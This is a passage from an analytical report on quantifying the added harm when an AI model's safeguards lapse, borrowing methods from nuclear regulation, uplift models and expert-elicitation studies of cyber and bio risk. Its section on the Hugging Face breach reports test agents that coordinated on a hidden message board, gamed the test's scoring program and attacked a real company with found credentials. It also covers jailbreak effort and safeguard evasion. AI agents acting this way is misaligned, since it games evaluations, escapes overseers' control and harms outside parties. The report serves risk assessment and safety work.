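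To estimate what a small test would miss, Jones and colleagues measure each test request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it produced none when tried. They take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that they should fall on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend the line. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An analyst could apply the same method to the intact and the degraded safeguard. However, the method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and the misuse experiments did not include attackers who adapt after a refusal. It also estimates the chance of a single harmful answer, while most attacks need more than one to succeed.

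### When attempts are not independent

The formula with N overstates the chance of at least one success if the attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose a thousand attackers all follow the same published plan, which has a 0.2% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for no one. The chance of at least one success is then 0.2%, not the 86% given by the formula. The expected number of successes is still 2, because all thousand attackers succeed if the plan works.

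Most real cases probably lie between these two. For example, there might be a 10% chance that a jailbreak gives each attacker a 2% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is useless. The average p is again 0.002, but the chance of at least one success among a thousand attackers is about 10%. For harms that add up, sharing a method leaves the expected total unchanged but makes the outcome more variable, with many quiet periods and an occasional very bad one.

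These comparisons all hold the average p fixed, but a shared method often raises it because later attackers can skip the search for a jailbreak. The analyst should therefore estimate p first and then adjust for correlation.

Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up, because all of them must fail before harm occurs. If ten independent safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time.

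Copies of a model, and even different models, can also behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the rest was. If one agent's remaining behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

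(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. Using several suppliers may therefore give less protection than a customer expects.

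Ross and colleagues had language models trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, prices moved closer to the true value as the share of traders that were language models increased. When all the traders were language models and received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers tested only trading and leave open whether the effect occurs in other settings.

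### The attack on Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence that misconduct can spread between agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the breach. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a known software flaw. The agents had separate sandboxes and no permission to communicate, but they installed software from the same internal repository.

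Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. One agent used the repository to set up a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked mostly on deceiving the program that scored the test. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to make the company's server share unrelated data. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked.

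The timing of the attack is better evidence that the agents influenced each other than the share that took part, which was 700 of 1,200, or 58%. If each agent had independently had a 58% chance of attacking, the total would have been about the same. But hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one of them confirmed the method and posted it on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

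It is less clear how much of this happened because the agents were copies of one model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents also faced the same problem of impossible tasks, and they gave each other instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Running the same tasks without a message board would help separate these causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published before the attack, warned that agents built on the same model may fail together but found limited evidence of this in deployed systems. The Hugging Face case took place in an internal test, so it does not supply that evidence.

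The attack also shows why a fixed probability per agent can be too low. METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The chance of success therefore grew with the number of agents in contact. For an incremental estimate, it seems best to count the attack as one attempt by a group of 700, because counting 700 separate attempts would ignore the cooperation that made it work. METR did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so its account cannot be used to estimate the difference in p.

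### Whether risk grows with the number of users

Williams and colleagues expect accidents to rise with the number of people exposed, so a model with twice as many users carries roughly twice the risk of accidents. New users differ somewhat from existing ones, however, and accidents could grow faster than the user count if a service spreads to teenagers or people in poor health.

The number of deliberate attacks depends on how many users are dangerous. When ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users, its user base grew by a fifth. If the new users were as likely to be attackers as everyone else, a rate of 20 serious attempts a year would become 24. If the people planning attacks already had accounts, the rate would stay at 20. New users can also come from a group with almost no attackers, such as a school system that adopts the product. The number of users may help an analyst choose a plausible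 range for A, but it cannot determine A.

Attackers may also have somewhere else to go. Someone whom a safeguard blocks can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no developer can ban the account or repair a classifier. If that model is nearly as useful, the lapse gave the attacker little. The earlier comparison with a competitor's unguarded model covered the cases in which all or half of the blocked attackers switch. For the general case, let w be the share who would switch and v the uplift they would get from the other model. The lapse then adds

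change in s × (u − w × v)

successes per attempt, where s is the share of attackers who get past the safeguard and u is the uplift from the original model. In the invented case, the change in s is 0.95 and u is 2 in 1,000. If 60% of blocked attackers would switch to an open-weight model with an uplift of 1 in 1,000, the lapse adds 1.3 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 1.9.

Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about other models and could easily switch to them, which is a reason to keep w well below 1 unless evidence supports a higher value. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more capable one, or lack the computing power to run an open-weight model. A lapse at a popular service could therefore help people who would never have set up a model of their own. If some attackers combine the two models, the formula would understate the risk.

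Substitution should not reduce the estimate for accidents. A person who receives dangerous health advice was not looking for it and would not have turned to another model to get it. The same applies to containment failures, since an agent is no less likely to break out of its sandbox because another company's model is available.

### Internal and limited-access models

User counts are least informative when a developer keeps its most capable model for its own staff or a small group of approved customers. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no public users, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers had no access to it by the time of the investigation. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that involved no members of the public.

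A few people with access to a high-uplift model can account for as much risk as a very large public. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 security specialists a model whose uplift is 2 in 100, ten times that of the public model. A lapse raises the share of attackers who get past its safeguards from 5% to 100%. If criminals use a stolen account for one serious attempt every year, a 36.5-day lapse adds 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.0019 expected successful attacks. That is half the figure for the public model, which has 20 serious attempts a year. If no open-weight model offers similar help, the estimate is not reduced for substitution.

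For such a model, the analyst would count the accounts with access, the ways an outsider could take one over, and the hours that agents run without supervision. A small, identified group is easier to investigate than a billion users. A developer with complete logs could review every session during the lapse and perhaps replace part of the estimate with a count of what people and agents tried to do.

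## Converting lost protection into expected harm

An analyst who knows how much protection a safeguard lost and for how long still needs the number of attempts A, their chance of success p and the harm per success H to calculate incremental risk. No published method appears to supply all three for a temporary lapse, but two come close. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues calculates p from the time attackers are willing to spend. A set of cyber risk models from SaferAI, a research organisation, combines past incidents with expert judgement to estimate how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much harm they cause.

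### How the uplift model works

Clymer and colleagues treat an attack as a project that becomes likelier to succeed the longer someone works on it. Their model has a curve p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and a distribution f(t) of the time attackers will spend. Averaging the curve over all attackers gives the p that the incremental-risk formula needs:

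p = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The distribution f stays the same throughout, but the curve has three versions. Specialists in the type of attack estimate the first, for a world without the AI assistant. They estimate the second, for an assistant without safeguards, with the help of tests of its dangerous capabilities. The third curve, for the assistant with its safeguards on, follows from the second and the safeguard evaluation. If an attacker makes Q requests per hour of work, then r requests take r/Q hours. Getting past the safeguards adds E(r) hours, so

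p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p unprotected (r/Q)

Safeguards reduce risk in the model because attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some run out of time or patience first. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without the assistant.

The published formula for the risk without the assistant contains a misprint, using the curve for the unprotected assistant instead. With that curve, any working safeguard would make the assistant's contribution to risk negative. The misprint does not affect the estimate for a lapse, because the risk without the assistant cancels out when the analyst subtracts the risk in one state of the safeguard from the risk in the other.

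Clymer and colleagues keep the parameter values for their example on an interactive website. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

### Substituting the degraded effort curve

To rate a lapse, an analyst would run the model with the effort curve for the intact safeguard and again with the curve for the degraded one:

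Incremental risk = T × A × H × ∫ [p degraded(t) − p intact(t)] f(t) dt

For example, an attacker facing the invented classifier needs 10 hours of evasion for each answer when the classifier is intact, 2.5 hours when it misses 4% of tries, and six minutes when it is off. Suppose the attacker also does 10 hours of useful work per answer, such as following the instructions. With the classifier intact, only half of the attacker's time is then useful work.

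Suppose also that 60% of attackers spend 100 hours on an attempt, 30% spend 200 and 10% spend 300. A hundred hours of useful work with the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and doubling the work quadruples the chance. Without the model, the same work takes two and a half times as long.

| State | Share of time spent on useful work | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
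| No assistant | all, but at 40% of the speed | 0.43 | – |
| Classifier intact | 50% | 0.68 | none |
| Classifier misses 4% | 80% | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| Classifier off | 99% | 2.65 | 1.97 |

With 20 attempts a year, switching the classifier off for 36.5 days adds 2 × 0.00197, or about 0.004 expected successful attacks, which is close to the earlier result. But the partial fault now adds more than half as much risk as a total loss, up from about a quarter in the earlier calculation. This is because the earlier attackers gave up if evasion took too long, while those in the uplift model carry on with less time for everything else. Real attackers probably do some of both, and evidence about when they quit would help an analyst choose between the two calculations.

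The analyst should keep the whole distribution of E(r), not just its average. If half of the attackers found a jailbreak at once and the other half needed 20 hours per answer, the average would still be 10 hours. But the intact classifier would let through 1.5 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 0.68, because the first half would lose no time.

The model can underestimate p intact for a strong safeguard because it assumes that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unprotected assistant, however long evasion takes. If each answer in the example took 40 hours of evasion, the formula would give 0.11 successes per 1,000 attempts, fewer than without the assistant. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so the analyst should not let p intact fall below the success rate without it. Without that correction, switching off this stronger classifier would appear to add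 2.54 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 2.21.

### Attempts that are only partly exposed

An attempt may last for months, and a lapse may cover only part of it. Clymer and colleagues account for this in the simulation behind their three-month figure. When the safeguards fail, the simulation finds the point on the unprotected curve that matches the chance of success the attacker has already reached, and the attacker continues along that curve from there.

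In the invented case, an attacker has 200 hours and loses half of them to the intact classifier. If the classifier stays intact, the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If it is off throughout, the chance is 3.9 in 1,000. If it fails halfway, the attacker does 50 hours of useful work before the failure and 99 after it, so the chance is 2.2 in 1,000. A failure lasting half the time therefore adds about 42% as much risk as one lasting throughout. The simple formula treats every day of exposure alike, so it would slightly overstate the risk here.

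The published pseudo-code has an error in one line that an analyst should correct before using it. The line adds the attacker's earlier progress to the unprotected curve, which already includes it. As a result, the attacker's calculated chance of success doubles the instant the safeguards fail. If the simulation used the same line, it overstated the risk after a jailbreak.

The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. This assumption could be badly wrong during a lapse, because someone who notices that the classifier is off could collect every answer in an afternoon.

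### SaferAI's scenario models

The uplift model leaves A and H to expert judgement. SaferAI's six-step method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, breaks these down further. An analyst first divides a field of risk into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Yearly risk in a scenario is then

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

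The first two terms multiply to give A. Keeping them separate lets the analyst distinguish an AI model that draws in new attackers from one that lets existing attackers work faster.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoices to a state that spies on another government. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do inside a computer network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given success in the step before.

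One scenario is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in a public website, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands payment. Without AI, the team put the chance of moving from one machine to others in the network at 65%, with a credible range of 50% to 80%. It put the final encryption step at 80%, with a range of 60% to 90%. All the technical steps together succeed in 6.4% of attacks. The average cost is about $815,000, of which $650,000 is recovery and $165,000 is ransom, because only about 30% of victims pay. With ten such gangs making 200 attacks each a year, the baseline is

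10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers made a rough check against ransom payments. By their figures, the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year. Scaled up to the estimated 3,000 people in the business, that is about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. The check supports the ransom estimate to within an order of magnitude but provides little evidence about the probability of each step.

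### How nine experts estimated the effect of AI

To estimate how AI changes this baseline, the team had to link a model's abilities to each term in the formula. It used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what an attacker could achieve with a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

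The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and then estimated again. With ten terms and five tasks per benchmark, a full set would have been 50 estimates per person. To shorten the work, the team skipped steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This single scenario still took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project on the forum LessWrong.

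The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the amount of damage, and they disagreed more about these when the benchmark task was harder. Their probability estimates varied less, though that may be only because a probability cannot exceed 1. A few answers were odd. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

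For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These differences multiply, so the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The simulated experts also sometimes assigned a lower risk to a model that could solve harder tasks, which should be impossible under the rules of the exercise.

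### The ranges in the ransomware scenario

The following figures come from the simulated experts. "Late 2025" means the best AI systems of that time, and "saturated" means a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Quantity | Late 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
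| Attacks per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Total yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The late-2025 range for total damage spans a factor of about 200, and the human experts were even less certain. The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are not directly comparable, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher. The chance of success in the table may also include extracting payment, which the 6.4% left out.

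Late-2025 AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. In those two, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also suspect an artefact of the method. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 4 and a range of 1 to 40, which gives a mean of 9.5. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 5 but narrows the range to 2 to 10, the mean falls to 5.3, so the expected harm drops even though the estimator judged that AI helps the attacker.

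An estimate for a lapse is also a difference between two means, so the same artefact could make it too small or even negative. An analyst can avoid this by asking experts to estimate the change directly, or by keeping the width of the range fixed unless the experts give a reason to change it.

SaferAI warns against using its numbers directly for decisions. It has not yet compared the models' predictions with real incidents. The late-2025 systems are also out of date, and the saturated column probably describes the strongest models of 2026 better.

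### Adding a safeguard to the cyber models

SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, so they contain no safeguards. The researchers suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For an incremental estimate, that factor should apply only to the extra risk from AI, as in the earlier formula p = q + s × u. If B is the yearly damage without AI, M the damage with full access, and s again the share of attackers who get past the safeguard, the risk is B + s × (M − B). A lapse then adds

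T × (change in s) × (M − B)

Suppose B is $100 million and M is $250 million. If the share who get past the safeguard rises from 5% to 100% for 36.5 days, the lapse adds 0.1 × 0.95 × $150 million, or about $14 million. The earlier invented case gave $19,000 for the same safeguard and dates. It had 20 attempts a year with a very small chance of success, whereas this scenario has thousands of attacks, several per cent of which succeed. The choice of scenario therefore changes the result far more than measuring the safeguard more precisely would.

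The $14 million is probably too high for one developer's lapse. M applies to the case where every attacker in the scenario uses AI of a given ability, whoever supplies it, so the figure still needs the earlier reduction for attackers who would switch models. The figure also includes people who take up ransomware because AI has made it easier, and few would do so during a five-week lapse. For a short lapse, it seems better to hold the number of gangs at its baseline and change only the other terms.

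Dividing an attack into steps is useful when a safeguard covers only some kinds of help. At late-2025 levels, most of the improvement that the human experts estimated for ransomware attacks came from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. If a fault restored a model's help with only that step and raised the step's success rate from 50% to 75%, the whole attack would become 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The analyst would not need new estimates for the other steps.

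### Whether to ask experts for the total instead

Fabien, a LessWrong commenter, doubted that multiplying many small estimates gives a better answer than asking experts for the yearly damage directly. He accepted that explicit models make reasoning easier to audit, but he thought the nuclear case was different because its estimates depend much more on the modelling. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and the organisers' choice of model hides that uncertainty.

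SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. They cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which points to studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour breaking questions down, but conceded that these studies may not apply to AI. Experts who answer a broad question may also have different scenarios in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. And a defender cannot tell from a single total which step of an attack to block. The researchers would like to use both approaches and correct the detailed model using the direct estimates, but have lacked the time and money.

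Fabien also objected that attacks may multiply once they become profitable, while defenders who lose too much money will improve their defences. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, each gang member earns roughly $150,000 a year after costs, about five times the salary the researchers assume for a Russian cybersecurity professional. If AI doubled the chance of success, the pay would double too, and more people would presumably want the job. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of gangs, but the model then treats that number as independent of the chance of success and the size of the ransom. The researchers agreed that the model's being static is probably the method's biggest drawback. They could link the terms statistically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link as well, and poor estimates might cancel the benefit.

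The objection is weaker for a lapse in a safeguard than for the release of a new model. Recruiting a gang or rebuilding a company's defences takes time, and most lapses will end before either is done. Existing gangs could still increase their attacks within days if they heard that a model was unguarded. An expert might have a reasonable view of yearly ransomware losses but is unlikely to have one of the harm from 36.5 days without a classifier, so a direct estimate of the total seems most useful as a check on B and M.

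GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses both approaches. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. GovAI's model divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage. GovAI concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. In a pilot survey, experts and forecasters also estimated the total directly. Their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that the capability was widely available. The two results are compatible, but the survey is not an independent check, because the respondents had an interim version of the report. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

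### What measured uplift adds

Benchmarks and expert estimates are substitutes for watching people attempt a task with and without AI. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in biology with 153 participants. Some could use language models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

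If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. A standard calculation puts the true effect between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7. The trial gives no evidence that the models helped people finish, but it does not rule out a sizeable uplift. An analysis devised after the trial estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty interval that includes no effect.

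Multiplying the single-task result across a sequence of steps could mislead an analyst. If each of four steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 3.8 times as likely to succeed. But the observed completion rate for the whole sequence was slightly lower with language models than without them. So few people finished that the two results do not contradict each other. Where a trial has measured the whole sequence, however, that result should count for more than a product of steps.

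Finishing a laboratory exercise is also far short of causing an epidemic. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* accounts for the remaining steps using historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and design worrying plans of attack by 10 percentage points. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

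If those figures described one model with no safeguards, and no other model offered similar help, a 36.5-day lapse that raised the share of attackers getting through from 5% to 100% would add about 1,100 expected deaths. Nearly all of that number depends on the assumed 10-point gain, which is larger than the trial's data suggest for mid-2025 models. But the trial's tasks may not match GovAI's, and newer models may help more. GovAI's published summary of the same work gives lower probabilities, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic.

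### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

| Input | Best available basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to get past the safeguard | Paired safeguard evaluation | Measured, but on paid testers |
| Time attackers will spend | Specialists' estimates | Judged |
| Number of attempts, A | Crime and incident data for common attacks, specialists for rare ones | Mostly judged |
| Chance of success without AI | Incident data, or the internet-only group in a trial | Partly measured |
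| Uplift from the model, u | Trials, or benchmarks that experts interpret | Rarely measured |
| Harm per success, H | Victims' reported costs for common attacks, past disasters for rare ones | Measured for ordinary crime, judged for catastrophes |

Even the measured inputs require judgement. SaferAI took its recovery cost from a survey of companies by the security firm Sophos. The average across companies of all sizes fell from $2.83 million in one year's survey to $1.53 million in the next, so the choice of year alone could almost double H. Rare disasters are also hard to account for in an average. SaferAI's experts estimated the mean damage per attack, but the researchers doubt that anyone can judge intuitively how much a few extreme losses add to it.

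If A and H are the same in both states, an error in either one changes the incremental risk but not the risk ratio, because they cancel in the ratio. If the estimate of A is ten times too high, the incremental risk is also ten times too high, however carefully testers measured the safeguard.

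## Dealing with the missing baseline

An analyst can estimate how many times riskier a model became during a lapse by testing the safeguard both intact and degraded. Estimating the model's risk before the lapse is much harder. The nuclear calculation starts from the plant's baseline core damage frequency (CDF), but no developer appears to have published a comparable figure for an AI model.

### Why an increase needs an absolute level

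Let B be the expected yearly harm with the safeguard intact and R the risk ratio, which is the risk with the safeguard degraded divided by the risk with it intact. A lapse of T years then adds

Incremental risk = (R − 1) × B × T

If the lapse triples the risk, the increase is twice the baseline for as long as the lapse lasts, so an analyst who doesn't know the baseline doesn't know the increase. The table shows this for the hypothetical 36.5-day lapse, during which 3 attempts per 1,000 succeed instead of 1.1.

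| Serious attempts per year | Yearly harm, safeguard intact | Risk ratio | Harm added by the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11,000 | 2.7 | $1,900 |
| 20 | $110,000 | 2.7 | $19,000 |
| 200 | $1.1 million | 2.7 | $190,000 |

A paired safeguard evaluation would give the same result in all three rows.

This seems to conflict with the view of Williams and colleagues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. They argue that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence, whereas relative risk allows useful comparisons even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. That is true of ratios and of comparisons of capability, such as whether a new model solves more hacking tasks than an old one. But they define marginal risk as a difference, and a difference in harm per year needs an absolute scale. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk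 Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, not as its output, because the score includes neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm.

Subtraction removes some unknowns, because anything that adds the same amount of risk in both states cancels, such as the attacks that would succeed without the model. In the nuclear derivation, the cut sets that do not involve the broken component also cancel. If the chance of success without the model were 10 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the lapse would still add 1.9 successes per 1,000 attempts, although the risk ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.2.

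The number of attempts and the harm per success do not cancel in this way, and for AI they are often the least certain inputs. The analyst still needs to estimate the absolute size of the risk that the safeguard affects, though not the total risk from the model.

### What a clean record rules out

A developer can't show that its model's baseline is close to zero just by pointing to three years of use without a disaster. If harmful events happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in Y years is e^(−λY). This falls to 5% when λY is about 3, so after Y years with no events the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/Y, which for three years is about one event a year.

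In the invented case, 0.022 attacks a year succeed with the safeguard intact. Three years without a successful attack are compatible with a rate 45 times as high. The chance of no successful attack in three years is 94% with the safeguard intact and 84% with it switched off throughout. For the 36.5-day lapse alone, the chances are 99.8% and 99.4%. The absence of harm during a lapse is therefore almost no evidence about how serious the lapse was.

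The bound also assumes that somebody would notice each event and trace it to the model. If only half of the events are noticed and traced, three years with no known events rule out only rates above two a year. This concern is realistic because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

Pooling several developers' records lowers the upper bound on the incident rate. Records from five developers, each with three years without an incident, would rule out rates above about 0.2 a year per developer, provided their models and safeguards were equally risky. There are at most about ten frontier developers, so pooling cannot lower the bound much further.

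### How nuclear power gets its figure

The reactor baseline could not come from a clean record either. Ruling out a CDF above 10⁻⁵ this way would take more than 3,000 years without core damage at any of the 95 operating US reactors. The US record is also not clean, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

Analysts instead calculate the figure from failures common enough to count. Suppose all 95 reactors resembled the invented plant and tested each emergency generator once a month. The industry would have about two losses of outside power a year, 57 failures of the first generator and 114 of the second. Crews would fail to restore outside power in time about twice a decade. The industry could estimate each of these rates within a few decades, even though all four failures together would damage a core somewhere in the country only about once in a thousand years.

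The NRC's plant models use industry-wide data of this kind. The agency also studies accident precursors, which are events and faults that brought a plant part of the way to core damage. The NRC's risk handbook says that agency analysts have examined over 900 precursors dating back to 1969, and its methods draw on that experience. Precursors are useful because they show how real faults combine, which separate counts of pump and generator failures cannot show.

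The resulting baseline still comes from a model, and no single plant has operated long enough to confirm it. In 2021, the NRC described risk models as approximations, however detailed they become, because nobody can fully specify how equipment fails, when events occur or what mistakes operators make. The baseline also depends on which hazards the model includes. The handbook covers fires, floods and earthquakes in one separate volume and accidents during shutdown in another.

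Outsiders can check little of this, because the NRC has restricted public access to the plant-specific models since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC also accepts more uncertainty in rating a finding than in a licensing decision, because a finding concerns a past fault that the operator has usually corrected, while a licensing decision might affect risk for the rest of the plant's life.

### Which AI events developers could count

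An AI model has no comparable list of parts. Training fits its internal structure to data, so developers lack a complete blueprint from which to predict failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out. The safeguards around the model are easier to divide into parts, because engineers designed the filters, account bans and monitors as separate steps. Developers could count several types of event at those steps.

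| Event | What it helps estimate | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Number of attempts | Most come from curious users, and one attacker may cause hundreds |
| Account ban | Number of attackers | The count rises when reviewers work harder, and one person may hold many accounts |
| Miss found in an audit | Share that gets past the safeguard | Reviewers find only the misuse they recognise |
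| Near miss, in which one safeguard fails and another prevents harm | Chance that the remaining safeguards fail too | Somebody has to notice the event and report it |

Audits are probably the most valuable of these, because they sample what the safeguards let through. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 dangerous conversations in a year and passes 100 million others. Reviewers read a random 100,000 of those it passed and find two dangerous ones. Scaling up gives an estimate of 2,000 misses, which would mean the classifier stopped only a third of the dangerous conversations. But with just two cases, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200. If the reviewers had found none, the zero-event bound would apply again, and there could still have been up to 3,000 misses. Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily would narrow the range.

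Incidents are easier to count when the model itself does the harm, because the developer can keep a transcript of every run. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests give a rate that can be counted this way, but it applies only to the conditions of those tests.

Some inputs still cannot be counted. Unnoticed attackers do not appear in any record, and a developer cannot tell from a blocked request whether the person was serious. After an attacker gets an answer, the developer usually cannot see whether the attack goes ahead. Crime reports provide some of this information for fraud and ransomware, but not for an engineered pandemic. Unlike a pump, whose failure rate is unaffected by who measures it, attackers also change their methods when developers start banning them.

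### How the NRC rates security findings

The NRC faces a similar problem with sabotage, and it rates security findings by a separate process that does not use ΔCDF. It describes this process in *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 9 July 2026. For many weaknesses in physical protection, inspectors judge how likely an attacker would be to find and exploit the weakness, and how much it would impair the plant's defences. The NRC does not explain in this document why it avoids ΔCDF.

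An undated draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors*, the procedure that inspectors follow, calls for qualitative criteria "due to the difficulty in assigning probabilistic factors" to security. The NRC's *Risk Informing Regulatory Approach to Security*, a staff note written after a 2010 workshop, explains that engineering analysis can't supply the initiating event, which here is the attack. Much of the NRC's security policy therefore rests on conditional risk, meaning the risk if an attack takes place.

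The draft has three levels of exploitability. A weakness built into a plant's procedures or training is level I if it lasted less than 30 days, level II if it lasted 30 days to a year, and level III if it lasted longer. Inspectors also consider whether an outsider could discover the weakness from public information. If several criteria apply, they average the levels and then read the colour from a matrix.

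| Impact on the plant's defences | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

In one of the draft's examples, an entire shift of security officers worked for 60 days without all the required training. The duration puts exploitability at level II and the impact is high, so the finding is White. The finding would still be White after 360 days, although a ΔCDF calculation would give an increase six times as large. The July basis document describes the same levels, averaging and type of matrix, but the NRC may have changed other details of the draft before issuing the final procedure.

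When staff leave sensitive security documents unattended, the rating depends on where the documents were and usually on how long they were there. It does not depend on whether an unauthorised person read them, because the operator may have no control over that. The same rule would suit AI safeguards well, and a regulator could ignore whether an attacker happened to use a lapse.

However, qualitative ratings can be inconsistent. The NRC reports that its earlier tools for rating unguarded openings, such as tunnels into a plant, gave results that were inaccurate or hard to repeat. *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (NRC, 2025) also proposed changes to make security findings less subjective.

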